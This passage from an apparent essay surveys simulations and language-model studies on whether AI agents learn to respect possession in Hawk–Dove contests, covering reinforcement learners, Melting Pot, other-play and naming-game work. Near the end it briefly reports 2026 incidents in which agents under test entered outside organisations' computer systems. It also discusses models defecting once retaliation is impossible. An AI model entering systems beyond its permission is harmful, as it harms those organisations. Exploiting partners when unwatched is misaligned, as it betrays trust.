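The second step of his argument does favour owners, because agents can't carry out long plans if their resources keep changing hands. This is close to Maynard Smith's point about infinite regress, and its force depends on how much is lost when a resource changes hands. In the earlier example of a repeated contest, the reverse rule collapsed if the same two players met more than about ten times on average. If the losses from taking a site and giving one up were a tenth as large, the rule would collapse only if they met more than about 100 times. An agent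 can hand over an idle processor almost instantly, so the argument gives little reason to expect other agents to respect a reservation on it. The case for leaving a processor with its holder is much stronger if it is three days into a calculation that would have to start again.

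## Simulations with reinforcement learners

A reinforcement learner is a program that tries different actions and repeats those that earn it the most. It starts with no rule about ownership, so simulations can test whether it learns to leave a resource to whoever holds it. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, by Michael Foley, Patrick Forber, Rory Smead and Christoph Riedl, the learners usually learned the opposite rule, in which the holder yields to the challenger.

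### Learning whom to visit

In each round of this simulation, every agent visits one other agent, and the two play Hawk–Dove. An agent cannot choose its visitors and may receive several in a round, or none. Each agent learns separately how to act as host, how to act as visitor, and whom to visit.

The agents use a learning rule from the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. An agent keeps a weight for each option and picks an option with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, apart from occasional random errors. After an encounter, the agent updates the weights for each choice it has just made:

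new weight = (1 − δ) × old weight + payoff

Only the option it chose receives the payoff, and the others receive zero. The constant δ, usually 0.01, makes agents gradually forget old results.

Payoffs range from 0 for a Hawk against a Hawk to 1 for a Hawk against a Dove. The usual game with V = 2 and C = 4 fits this scale if we add 1 to every payoff and divide by 3. A Dove then earns 0.33 against a Hawk and 0.67 against another Dove.

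Suppose there are 20 agents and all weights start at 1. In the first round, agent A visits agent B and plays Hawk, B plays Dove, and nobody else visits B. A earns 1 and B earns 0.33, which changes their later choices as follows:

| Choice | New weight of this option | New weight of the alternatives | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visits B again | 1.99 | 17.82 (18 other agents) | 5% | 10% |
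| A plays Hawk as visitor | 1.99 | 0.99 | 50% | 67% |
| B plays Dove as host | 1.32 | 0.99 | 50% | 57% |

If both had played Hawk, neither would have earned anything. All the weights involved would have shrunk by 1%, leaving the probabilities unchanged. Fighting therefore carries no direct penalty, and these agents learn to avoid it because other choices earn more.

### Why hosts learn to yield

When agents visited each other at random and both roles had the same payoffs, the populations split evenly between Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois. When agents learned whom to visit, anti-Bourgeois was by far the most common result. The simulations ran for a million rounds, covered nearly the whole range of possible payoffs, and produced the same pattern in populations of 20 to 2,000 agents.

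This happens because visitors earn more from hosts that yield, whether they play Hawk or Dove. At first, visitors play Hawk half the time. With the payoffs above, they average 0.83 when they visit a host that always yields and 0.17 when they visit one that always fights. They therefore return to the yielding hosts and learn there that Hawk earns more than Dove. These hosts now face mostly Hawks, so they earn 0.33 by yielding and nothing by fighting, which reinforces yielding. Hosts that fight receive few visitors and have little influence on what visitors learn.

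Most populations passed through a stage in which a few yielding hosts became hubs that attracted nearly everyone. A hub also had to visit somebody, and when it visited another hub, it learned to play Hawk as a visitor. It then followed the full anti-Bourgeois rule, and the rest of the population soon learned the rule too. Random errors helped hubs find each other. Without errors, populations usually got stuck in a mixture where the hubs followed anti-Bourgeois among themselves and all other agents played Hawk in both roles.

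Partner choice also makes anti-Bourgeois harder to displace. Once every host yields, visitors get nothing from a host that starts fighting, so they go elsewhere. But in a Bourgeois population, a host that yields by mistake attracts more visits, because a peaceful visitor gets 0.67 from it instead of 0.33.

Anti-Bourgeois often prevailed even when the payoffs favoured owners. For example, if yielding to a Hawk earns a visitor 0.4 but a host only 0.3, the two sides earn a total of 1.4 under Bourgeois and 1.3 under anti-Bourgeois. With moderate differences like this, populations still usually learned anti-Bourgeois. Bourgeois became the more common result only when the payoffs very strongly favoured yielding as a visitor or fighting as a host. Agents that were slower to learn whom to visit also ended up with anti-Bourgeois less often.

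The even split with random partners is not guaranteed for every population of learners. *Overcoming the Tragedy of the Commune in the Hawk-Dove game* (De Beule, 2012) used a similar learning rule with random partners, and the agents could tell only who was the first player and who the second. They did not always reach a shared convention, because some became fixed in their habits before they agreed. When new agents regularly replaced old ones, either convention could emerge. The errors in the later simulation probably have the same effect as these newcomers, since both keep a population experimenting.

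In both studies, conventions formed among agents that had no beliefs about each other. This differs from Hume's account, in which people come to expect restraint, and from Lewis's definition, which requires such expectations.

### When some agents are stronger

Differences in strength help owners in many biological models. In *Avoiding the bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) gave every agent a rank. When two Hawks met, the higher-ranked one earned f and the other earned nothing. A Dove earned 0.4 against a Hawk and 0.6 against a Dove.

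When f was below 0.4, even the strongest agent did better by yielding to a Hawk than by fighting it, and all agents could follow a convention. Above 0.4, the top-ranked agent played Hawk in both roles. With random partners, more agents did the same as f rose. In populations of 20, the convention broke down near f = 0.7, and above that value the stronger half always played Hawk and the weaker half always played Dove.

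When agents could choose whom to visit, most of them kept to a convention however large f was, but once f exceeded 0.4 that convention was always anti-Bourgeois. Visitors learned to choose hosts they could beat, so the host was usually the weaker of the two and did best to yield. This is the reverse of Parker's sorting process, in which strong animals accumulate among the owners by winning sites, whereas no agent in these simulations becomes a host by winning a fight.

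Foley and colleagues also let rank depend on accumulated earnings. Agents that rose to the top began to fight at home, lost their visitors and income, and fell in rank again. Over time all agents earned about the same, and visitors played Hawk throughout.

### Whether a host is an owner

*Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* concludes that territoriality is probably widespread because territories are valuable to hold, not because respect for owners is a useful convention. *Convention and the Origins of Ownership*, published in *Philosophy of Science*, builds on the simulations to question accounts of ownership as a convention. It argues that if ownership were only a convention, and individuals could choose whom to meet, intruders should usually win. In nature they usually lose, so something else must favour owners.

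This inference treats a host as an owner, which is doubtful. An owner that gives way to an intruder loses its territory, so it cannot profit by giving way repeatedly. But a host in the simulation remains a host after giving way, and can give way to several more visitors in the same round. With the payoffs used above, a hub that yields to 19 visitors earns 6.3 in one round, while each visitor earns 1.

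The agents learn something closer to hospitality, which the researchers call a host–guest norm. A guest may get the best food and the best chair, but then goes home. This norm is compatible with complete respect for the host's ownership of the house, and even depends on it, because a visitor who refused to leave would soon stop being treated as a guest.

The researchers acknowledge that they left out eviction, or at least assumed that an evicted agent could easily find another territory. They also note that a severe shortage of territories might change the results. Eviction and scarcity matter most in Grafen's argument and in the population model of Kokko and colleagues, so the simulations are weak evidence about contests in which the loser has to leave.

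Owners in *Punish the thief* lose food to intruders, so they gain when intruders avoid them. Hosts in the simulation, by contrast, earn something from most visits and never lose anything, so being avoided reduces their income. They also could not learn the value of deterrence, because their weights for hosting change only when somebody visits. A fairer test would make hosts that yield give up their place and search for another.

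The inference is stronger for contests in which the visitor takes only a share. For example, an agent that lends out spare processing time keeps the machine whatever the outcome. Other agents might well learn to approach the lenders that give way, and lenders that earned something from every request might learn to keep giving way.

### Territories in virtual worlds

In other simulations, agents move around a map and hold ground by physically keeping others off it. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), 12 agents collected apples. Apples grew back faster where more remained, and not at all once a patch was bare. In one experiment, a single agent could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 of the 1,000 steps in an episode.

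That agent learned to keep the others out of a small area. It let the apples there grow back and collected more than its rivals, who stripped the rest of the map. Perolat and colleagues say they had to give the agent an advantage for it to have a chance of excluding others. The result therefore shows what an agent can do with a weapon that nobody else has, but it isn't evidence that equal agents would respect a holder.

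Even when all 12 agents had the beam, one could gain an advantage if the map had walled areas with a single entrance. The first agent to learn to guard such an area could take most of the apples for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up when the areas were equally productive, but not when one area was more productive than the rest. On maps with more entrances or no walls, the first learner had no lasting lead. An area with one entrance is easy to defend, much like the burrows that make gobies and fiddler crabs better fighters.

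The agents also had little reason to avoid conflict. Late in training, on an open map, agents that used the beam earned more than those that didn't, however many others used it. This corresponds to a Hawk–Dove game in which V exceeds C, where Hawk is the only stable strategy. A hit removed an agent for only 2.5% of the episode, so the penalty for being hit may have been too small for a convention to form.

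Later environments made conflict more damaging. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a collection of virtual worlds in which agents that have trained together meet unfamiliar ones. In one of them, Territory: Open, agents claim ground by colouring it and earn rewards from what they hold. They can divide the map peacefully, but they can also permanently destroy ground, making it useless to everyone. A second version has separate rooms, which provide an obvious way to divide the map.

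*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a further version, Territory: Inside Out, in which agents start in a maze and paint walls in their own colours as they move towards the centre. It also describes two apple-harvesting worlds, one where a single agent can defend a room of apples and one where it takes two.

These worlds involve territory, but the standard score is the average reward of the agents under test. A high score could come from respecting others' territory, driving others away or painting quickly. To detect a Bourgeois rule, researchers would have to assign possession at random, as the Rome experiment did with students.

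High scores in Melting Pot are weak evidence of social skill. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for testing in 51 unfamiliar situations. The best entries did particularly well in situations that required none of the social abilities the analysis measured. Some lower-scoring entries appeared better at following conventions. The winning team had written rules by hand for each environment. Tešić and colleagues caution that the estimates are uncertain because some abilities mattered in only a few situations.

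### Separately trained agents

Cross-play means testing agents with partners they were not trained with. In the first Melting Pot experiments, some agents did well with their training partners but much worse with unfamiliar ones. For example, agents trained to maximise the group's reward had learned only to cooperate, and other agents exploited them.

Ownership conventions could fail in the same way even if every agent learned well. With random partners and equal payoffs, two separately trained populations would learn opposite conventions half the time, and their members would clash when they met. Letting agents choose whom to visit should make disagreement rarer. If 90% of populations learned anti-Bourgeois, two populations picked at random would disagree only 18% of the time, but most pairs that agreed would share the convention that hosts give way.

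Hengyuan Hu and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two players are rewarded only if they choose the same one of ten levers. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained with copies of itself settles on one of the nine, and a stranger has probably settled on a different one. Other-play trains an agent with partners whose labels for equivalent options have been shuffled. The agent learns to choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one a stranger can also identify.

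Owner and intruder are interchangeable roles in the basic Hawk–Dove game, so other-play would give an agent no reason to prefer Bourgeois over the opposite convention. If agents had to treat both roles alike, the stable result would be the original mixture of Hawk and Dove. But if there is some loss whenever a resource changes hands, the two conventions are no longer equivalent, and separately trained agents could both identify Bourgeois as better, provided they represent the contest in the same way. Hu and colleagues also designed other-play for partners with a shared goal, whereas each contestant in Hawk–Dove wants the other to yield.

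Julian Stastny and colleagues (2021) studied such conflicts of interest in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Their agents faced bargaining problems with several cooperative outcomes, where each side preferred a different one. Agents that had learned different norms often failed to cooperate. Agents that could adapt to more than one norm cooperated more, but other agents could exploit their flexibility.

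The same difficulty arises in Hawk–Dove. Suppose an adaptive agent learns to play Dove against any opponent that keeps playing Hawk. A stubborn agent that always plays Hawk then earns 2 in every contest with it, twice what either would average under a shared convention. A developer who expects their agent to meet adaptive ones therefore has a reason to train a stubborn one, but if two developers do this, their agents will fight when they meet.

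Newer methods better predict what an unfamiliar partner will do. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), agents that predicted their partner's intentions did better than the alternatives tested, even when the partner was often out of sight. The tasks included cooking and mining together, where both agents gained from a correct prediction. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) also trains agents on Chicken, another name for Hawk–Dove, with partners whose behaviour is already fixed. In such a contest, an agent that correctly predicts that its opponent will yield has an incentive to take the resource, so better prediction does not necessarily protect owners.

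## Tests with language models

The reinforcement learners began with no information about ownership, but a large language model has learned from human writing, which is full of people who claim things, lend them and accuse each other of theft. Two language models might therefore agree on who should keep an item even if they have never competed for one.

An agent that follows the Bourgeois rule has to tell who the owner is, behave differently as owner and as intruder, and meet opponents that follow the same rule. Recent studies have separately tested language models on something close to each of these requirements, but none includes a contest over a possession.

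### Judging who owns a thing

In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 42 short disputes over things such as a lost dog, a shared piano and a necklace made from someone else's gold. They asked 108 participants in China and 24 language model configurations to divide 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the thing belonged to each.

Similarity is the share of points on which two answers agree. Answers of 100–0 and 60–40 have a similarity of 0.6, because 40 points would have to move to make them identical. On average, a model's answer was about as similar to a person's (0.698) as another person's was (0.700). Two models' answers were more similar to each other (0.829).

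That doesn't mean the models shared people's views. Suppose half of all people give all the points to one claimant and half give them all to the other. Two people picked at random then have an average similarity of 0.5. A person and a model that always splits the points evenly also have a similarity of 0.5, even though nobody agrees with the model. The models tended to divide the points more evenly than people did, averaging 0.79 on a scale from 0 for a single owner to 1 for an equal division, compared with 0.51 for people.

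Three of the disputes show what this does to the verdicts. Where two figures appear, the answers formed two separate groups:

| Dispute | Points for | Centre of people's answers | Centre of models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber that one person uncovers and another picks up | The person who picks it up | 100 | 40 and 70 |
| A sword forged from someone else's iron | The maker | 14 and 70 | 70 |
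| A tent that two partners shared | The original buyer | 51 and 100 | 70 |

The amber case comes closest to testing possession. Someone searching a public beach digs a piece of amber out of the sand, but a wave carries it off before she can pick it up. Another person, who knows nothing of this, later finds it and takes it. People mostly gave everything to the person who took it, much as the court in *Pierson v. Post* decided against the hunter who had only chased the fox. The models gave the first finder a substantial share for having uncovered it.

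Splitting the amber would not prevent a fight, though it may be fair. In Hawk–Dove, each side has to know whether to defend or retreat, and an agent that believes it owns 40% of something indivisible doesn't know which to do.

Recognition by third parties may also affect models' judgements of ownership more than people's. In one dispute, a man has lived for years in a cottage that somebody else inherited, and the neighbours have come to regard it as his. Xiao and colleagues compared related disputes with and without such recognition. Where others recognised the later holder as the owner, models gave him 16 points more, while people gave him about 4 points fewer. The disputes also differed in other ways, so recognition may not fully explain these changes.

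All of these are judgments about other people's disputes. Xiao and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether such judgments guide a model's own behaviour. In young children, inferences about first possession differ from what the children do when they want the toy themselves.

### Taking different roles

Two Bourgeois players avoid a fight because one does the opposite of the other. That could be hard for two copies of the same model because they reason alike. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single rounds against copies of themselves. The copies couldn't communicate, but each knew that its opponent was the same model. Pairs were scored from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for earning as much as in the worst symmetric equilibrium.

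In one of the games, both players gain only if they choose different actions. Several open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) scored below −0.5 because both copies of the model kept making the same choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are hosted by their developers, mostly avoided this.

It isn't obvious how they did. If two copies are in exactly the same position and choose independently between two actions, each picks a given action with the same probability p. They then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half, however well each predicts the other. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player index to break the tie. But the software queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and if the models could see their numbers, or whose payoffs came first in the table, they could have used that difference to break the tie. The result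 would then be modest evidence that arbitrary cues in general help models coordinate, but not that possession does.

The study also included Chicken (Hawk–Dove). Most open-weight models scored near zero, while Gemma 3 12B reached 0.76. A pair that always yields gets the top score in this game without taking different roles, because with V = 2 and C = 4, two Doves earn 2 in total, the same as a Hawk and a Dove. Gemma 3 12B scored below −0.5 in the game that rewards only different choices, so its success at Chicken probably came from both copies backing down, a strategy that a Hawk would exploit.

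Models from different developers can also lack a shared convention, even when they want the same result. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice can see whether a cat or a dog is behind a wall and Bob can't. Alice can switch on a light as a signal, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. They jointly gain 10 points if Bob then names the right animal and lose 10 if he names the wrong one. "Light on means cat" works as well as "light on means dog", provided both players use the same code. Since they have never agreed on one, removing the wall is the safe choice.

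In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither code was better, then chose "on means cat" as the usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code the natural convention and guessed dog. Gemini used its code consistently enough to succeed with copies of itself, so testing it only against itself would have hidden the problem. Cross-play exposes the same failure in trained learners.

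Two of the other games require players to take turns. One is based on a video of two self-driving cars at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other to go. In the game, two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel with a stretch in the middle that only one can occupy. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, each paired with itself, almost always got through, though GPT-5.2 needed about nine turns on average. The tunnel resembles Sugden's bridge, but both agents start equally far from the narrow part, so they can't use the cue Sugden relied on, that one driver was closer.

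Hayler and colleagues also tried giving agents a shared set of principles. The version they wrote by hand rules out any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention, including one in which the players' roles could be swapped. This cut failures in the cat-and-dog game to zero, because the agents now removed the wall. The principles worked less well when one agent had to go first. In a game with a bridge that collapses if both agents stay on it, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, because each agent waited for the other. Its average score still improved from −150 to −16, so the bridge had apparently stopped collapsing.

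The principle would rule out both Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois for owners and intruders, as other-play would, unless the agents found a non-arbitrary difference between the roles.

### Settling on a convention

Groups of language models can develop conventions of their own. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 copies of one model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly paired copies each chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The copies remembered their last five interactions and did not know they belonged to a larger group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use the same letter.

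Individual agents' preferences only partly explain why some letters won much more often than others. In a version with just Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 showed no clear preference at first, choosing M 50.8% of the time. They then responded differently to equivalent failures. After failing with M and then Q, an agent chose M next in 85% of cases, but after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q in only 45%. As these differences accumulated, M usually became the convention.

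Reinforcement learners with random partners settled on Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois equally often, but the naming game suggests that language models need not divide evenly. If they respond differently to two letters, they could easily respond differently to two words with a long moral history. The labels "owner" and "intruder" would probably make them favour Bourgeois, while "host" and "guest" might make them favour anti-Bourgeois. However, both players in the naming game that Ashery and colleagues studied want to match, whereas a Bourgeois intruder gives up something it wants.

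The committed group needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Populations running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter even without a committed group. A rule that favoured intruders might be unstable among language models for the same reason, even though the payoffs would support it.

Critics have objected that the models may be reproducing published experiments from their training data. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, examined this with 12 small open-weight models, again using copies of one model at a time. Ten of the 12 formed a convention in the naming game. Six had formed one by 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect it. Detailed records were available for five of these six, and they show that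 the players matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list, whereas one in ten would match by chance.

The agents agreed instantly, with no apparent negotiation, but they had all seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the five models still settled on the same name as before, but took 75 to 129 interactions. The instant agreement therefore came partly from the order of the list and partly from a shared leaning towards one name. A standard simulation of agents without this leaning needed a median of 2,076 interactions.

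Bin Tareaf also tested whether models respond to payoffs or repeat a familiar pattern of play. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection usually leaves both with nothing, but people often reject offers below about a third. In an altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models did. Qwen3-32B began to reject low offers but accepted 33 and 37, so its cut-off was closer to the human one than to 40.

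A model might respect owners in the same way, from habit and regardless of how much it could lose in a fight. As with the students in Rome, this habit would look just like the Bourgeois strategy until the potential loss became small, and then it would protect owners better than the strategy would. The habit might also be fragile. Swapping the order in which the instructions listed two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger ones may respond to payoffs more sensibly.

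### How different the models are

Neither naming study mixed different models, but Critch's argument concerns minds that differ far more than copies of one model do. Mixing models from several developers would test it better, if the models are diverse enough. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers. They scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on coordination, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did.

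Behavior also changed between versions of the same developer's models. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across successive Google Flash models. An agent that had learned what to expect from one version could therefore be badly wrong about the next.

The models also differed in what they did when nobody could retaliate. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in the ninth round but never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Affonso's figures are more relevant to unguarded property than to confrontations with an owner. A model that exploits its partner as soon as punishment becomes impossible might well take the driftwood while its owner was away. The figures don't show which models would retreat from an owner, because defection in a single round of the prisoner's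 dilemma gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does, whereas a Bourgeois intruder retreats because fighting would leave it worse off.

Models from different developers vary in how readily they cooperate, but less in their answers about ownership. The similarity between those answers was 0.829, well above that between people's, most likely because the models learned from much of the same writing. If all 24 models came to answer that a thing belongs to its holder, that would be weak evidence that very different minds would reach this conclusion independently, since the models are closer to one independent source than to 24.

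For two agents that want the same processor, though, it doesn't matter why they agree. Shared training could give them a common convention without any contact between their developers. Hayler and colleagues found an example when models from five developers wrote programs for a card game with two equally good codes. The programs nearly always matched, because the models had paired A with 1 and C with 2.

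Agreement broke down when two cues competed. In another game, the players had to pick the same lever, and one lever had a big red arrow on it while another had a slightly higher reward. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher reward. Ownership disputes often involve competing cues too, since the agent holding a thing may not be the one that made it or needs it most. To agree in such cases, agents would need to learn a common ranking of cues from their shared training, as well as the cues themselves.

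### What a direct test would need

None of these studies lets one model decide whether to take something another model holds, so they contain no observations of a language model guarding a possession, taking one or deferring to its holder. In several incidents in 2026, agents under test entered outside organisations' computer systems. These were not contests between equals, because the agents had no comparable holdings at risk and the other side was an organisation rather than another agent.

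Researchers could easily adapt the Rome experiment with students by pairing models from different developers and giving the tokens to one model in each pair at random. Every model should play both owner and intruder, because a model that always yields would appear to follow the ownership convention if it were tested only as the intruder.

The wording would need as much care as the payoffs. Experimenters could describe the two sides of the same contest as owner and intruder, as host and guest, or only as the player who has the tokens and the player who doesn't. If intruders retreated only under the first description, they would be responding to the word "owner". Retreating under all three, but starting to attack once the cost of losing fell well below the value of the tokens, would be much better evidence of the Bourgeois strategy.
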